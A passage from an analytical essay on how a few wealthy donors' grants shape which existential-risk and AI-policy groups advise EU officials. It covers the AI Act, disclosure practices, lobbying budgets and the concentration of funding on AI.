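Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, made the best-known version of this criticism from inside the field. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field's dominant approach rests on a moral outlook few people share, and that the public should have more say in its policy recommendations. In a post about the paper, Cremer objected to a handful of wealthy donors and their advisers steering a whole field, and reported that colleagues had feared losing funding if they criticized its leading figures. Researchers with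 that fear may censor themselves even if no donor has ever punished anyone.

The EU AI Act shows how the problem could affect EU policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants from Tallinn to all three groups that worked on the Act's rules for the most capable models: the Future of Life Institute in 2020, Pour Demain in 2024, and The Future Society in every year since 2020 except 2021. An official who met all three might have thought she heard three independent opinions. The grants don't show that Tallinn told anyone what to say. He probably chose groups that already agreed with him, and general support lets them spend the money as they like. But his choices affect which opinions have full-time staff to argue for them.

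The donors also have financial interests. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, which the AI Act regulates, and FTX held a large stake. It is unclear how these investments would affect the donors' views on regulation, because costly rules might hurt Anthropic or might hurt its smaller rivals more. The Future of Life Institute asked for an outside body to check models before release. That would have constrained Anthropic too, so the request is hard to explain as a service to investors. Officials should still know about the investments when they weigh the advice.

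Defenders can point out that much of this funding is disclosed. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy publish the figures for their grants on their own pages, and few corporate lobbyists disclose as much about who pays for a particular argument. The Centre for Future Generations discloses less. Its annual report gives its total income but not the amount each supporter gave, and it shows supporters mostly as logos. Disclosure also helps only officials who look for it, and an official preparing for six meetings in a day may not look.

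A better reply is that industry spends far more on lobbying. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, about 20 times the Centre for Future Generations' entire budget. Without private donors, companies would face even less opposition. But the €151 million covers lobbying on all digital law, and companies spend little of it on extinction risk. On that subject, the donor-funded groups may well have more resources than anyone else lobbying in Brussels. Campaigners on discrimination or surveillance are the most likely to lose out, because they compete with these groups for the same officials' time.

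Tallinn has paid for some of those campaigners too. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $142,000 for the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, which works on civil liberties. The Simon Institute received almost exactly the same amount outright. In the 2024 round, a separate panel on fairness allotted $2.3 million, or 12% of the total. These grants weaken the claim that he funds only his own side of the argument, although he still decides what share the other side gets.

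Public money would make the groups less dependent on rich individuals, but little of it is available for work on extinction. It would also create a different dependence, since a think tank that relies on Commission grants has a reason to soften its criticism of the Commission. Research councils are more independent of ministers, and they have supported work on the distant future at the Institute for Futures Studies. But they fund research, and rarely pay anyone to draft amendments.

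### Did the groups follow the evidence or the money?

The Simon Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory both began with all catastrophic risks and narrowed to AI, and much of the funding narrowed in the same way. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis posted on the EA Forum, uses organizations' websites to classify the work of 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for funding. It estimates that about $29.4 million of the year's $34.2 million, or 86%, went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Catastrophic risks outside those two fields got about $161,000, less than 0.5%. The analyst had the impression that earlier rounds were more varied, with more for nuclear risk and for resilience to all hazards.

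Many earlier grantees had also moved to AI, so the percentages don't show whether the fund or the groups moved first. ALLFED is a clearer case because it kept working on food. It received $1.16 million from Tallinn in 2023, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. Its funding rose to $581,000 in 2026, but all except $19,000 of that came from Moskovitz. Panels change every year, so the fall may partly reflect who was on them. Still, any group watching ALLFED could see that continuing to work on food shortages was a financial risk.

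Comparing the seven organizations also suggests that funding affects which risks a group works on. The Global Challenges Foundation, which has its own endowment, still covers a broad range of risks, and the Centre for Future Generations, which began with large gifts, still works on several technologies. The Simon Institute had to keep applying to donors interested in AI and gave up its other subjects. But founders who already worry about AI are also more likely to seek such donors, so the pattern could appear even if nobody changed their mind because of money. The Observatory is a partial exception because it turned to AI while receiving very little funding.

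OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the Simon Institute had new reasons to take AI seriously and to look for donors at almost the same time. Open Philanthropy's grant came after the institute had changed course, so the grant itself cannot have caused the change, though the hope of one might have contributed. The grant page still describes the institute as working on global catastrophic risks in general, but Open Philanthropy filed the grant under AI, which suggests that AI was its reason for paying.

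Dated documents could show whether evidence or funders led the groups to work on AI. The case for evidence would be much stronger if the Simon Institute's board chose AI before anyone discussed which donors would support it. If the institute first applied for money to work on pandemics and switched to AI after being refused, the case for funders would be much stronger. Donors could help by publishing the subjects of the applications they reject, without naming the applicants. If grants for AI later ended and the groups kept working on it at lower salaries, conviction would be the better explanation.

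Donors can change which subjects get studied without changing any group's mind, and even complete records of the groups' motives would not show this. Suppose ten groups each choose a subject honestly, five of them AI and five pandemics or food, and donors renew only the grants for AI. Three years later, nearly every surviving group works on AI, although none switched subjects to please a donor. European officials would then hear mostly about AI, from advisers who could truthfully say they had followed the evidence.
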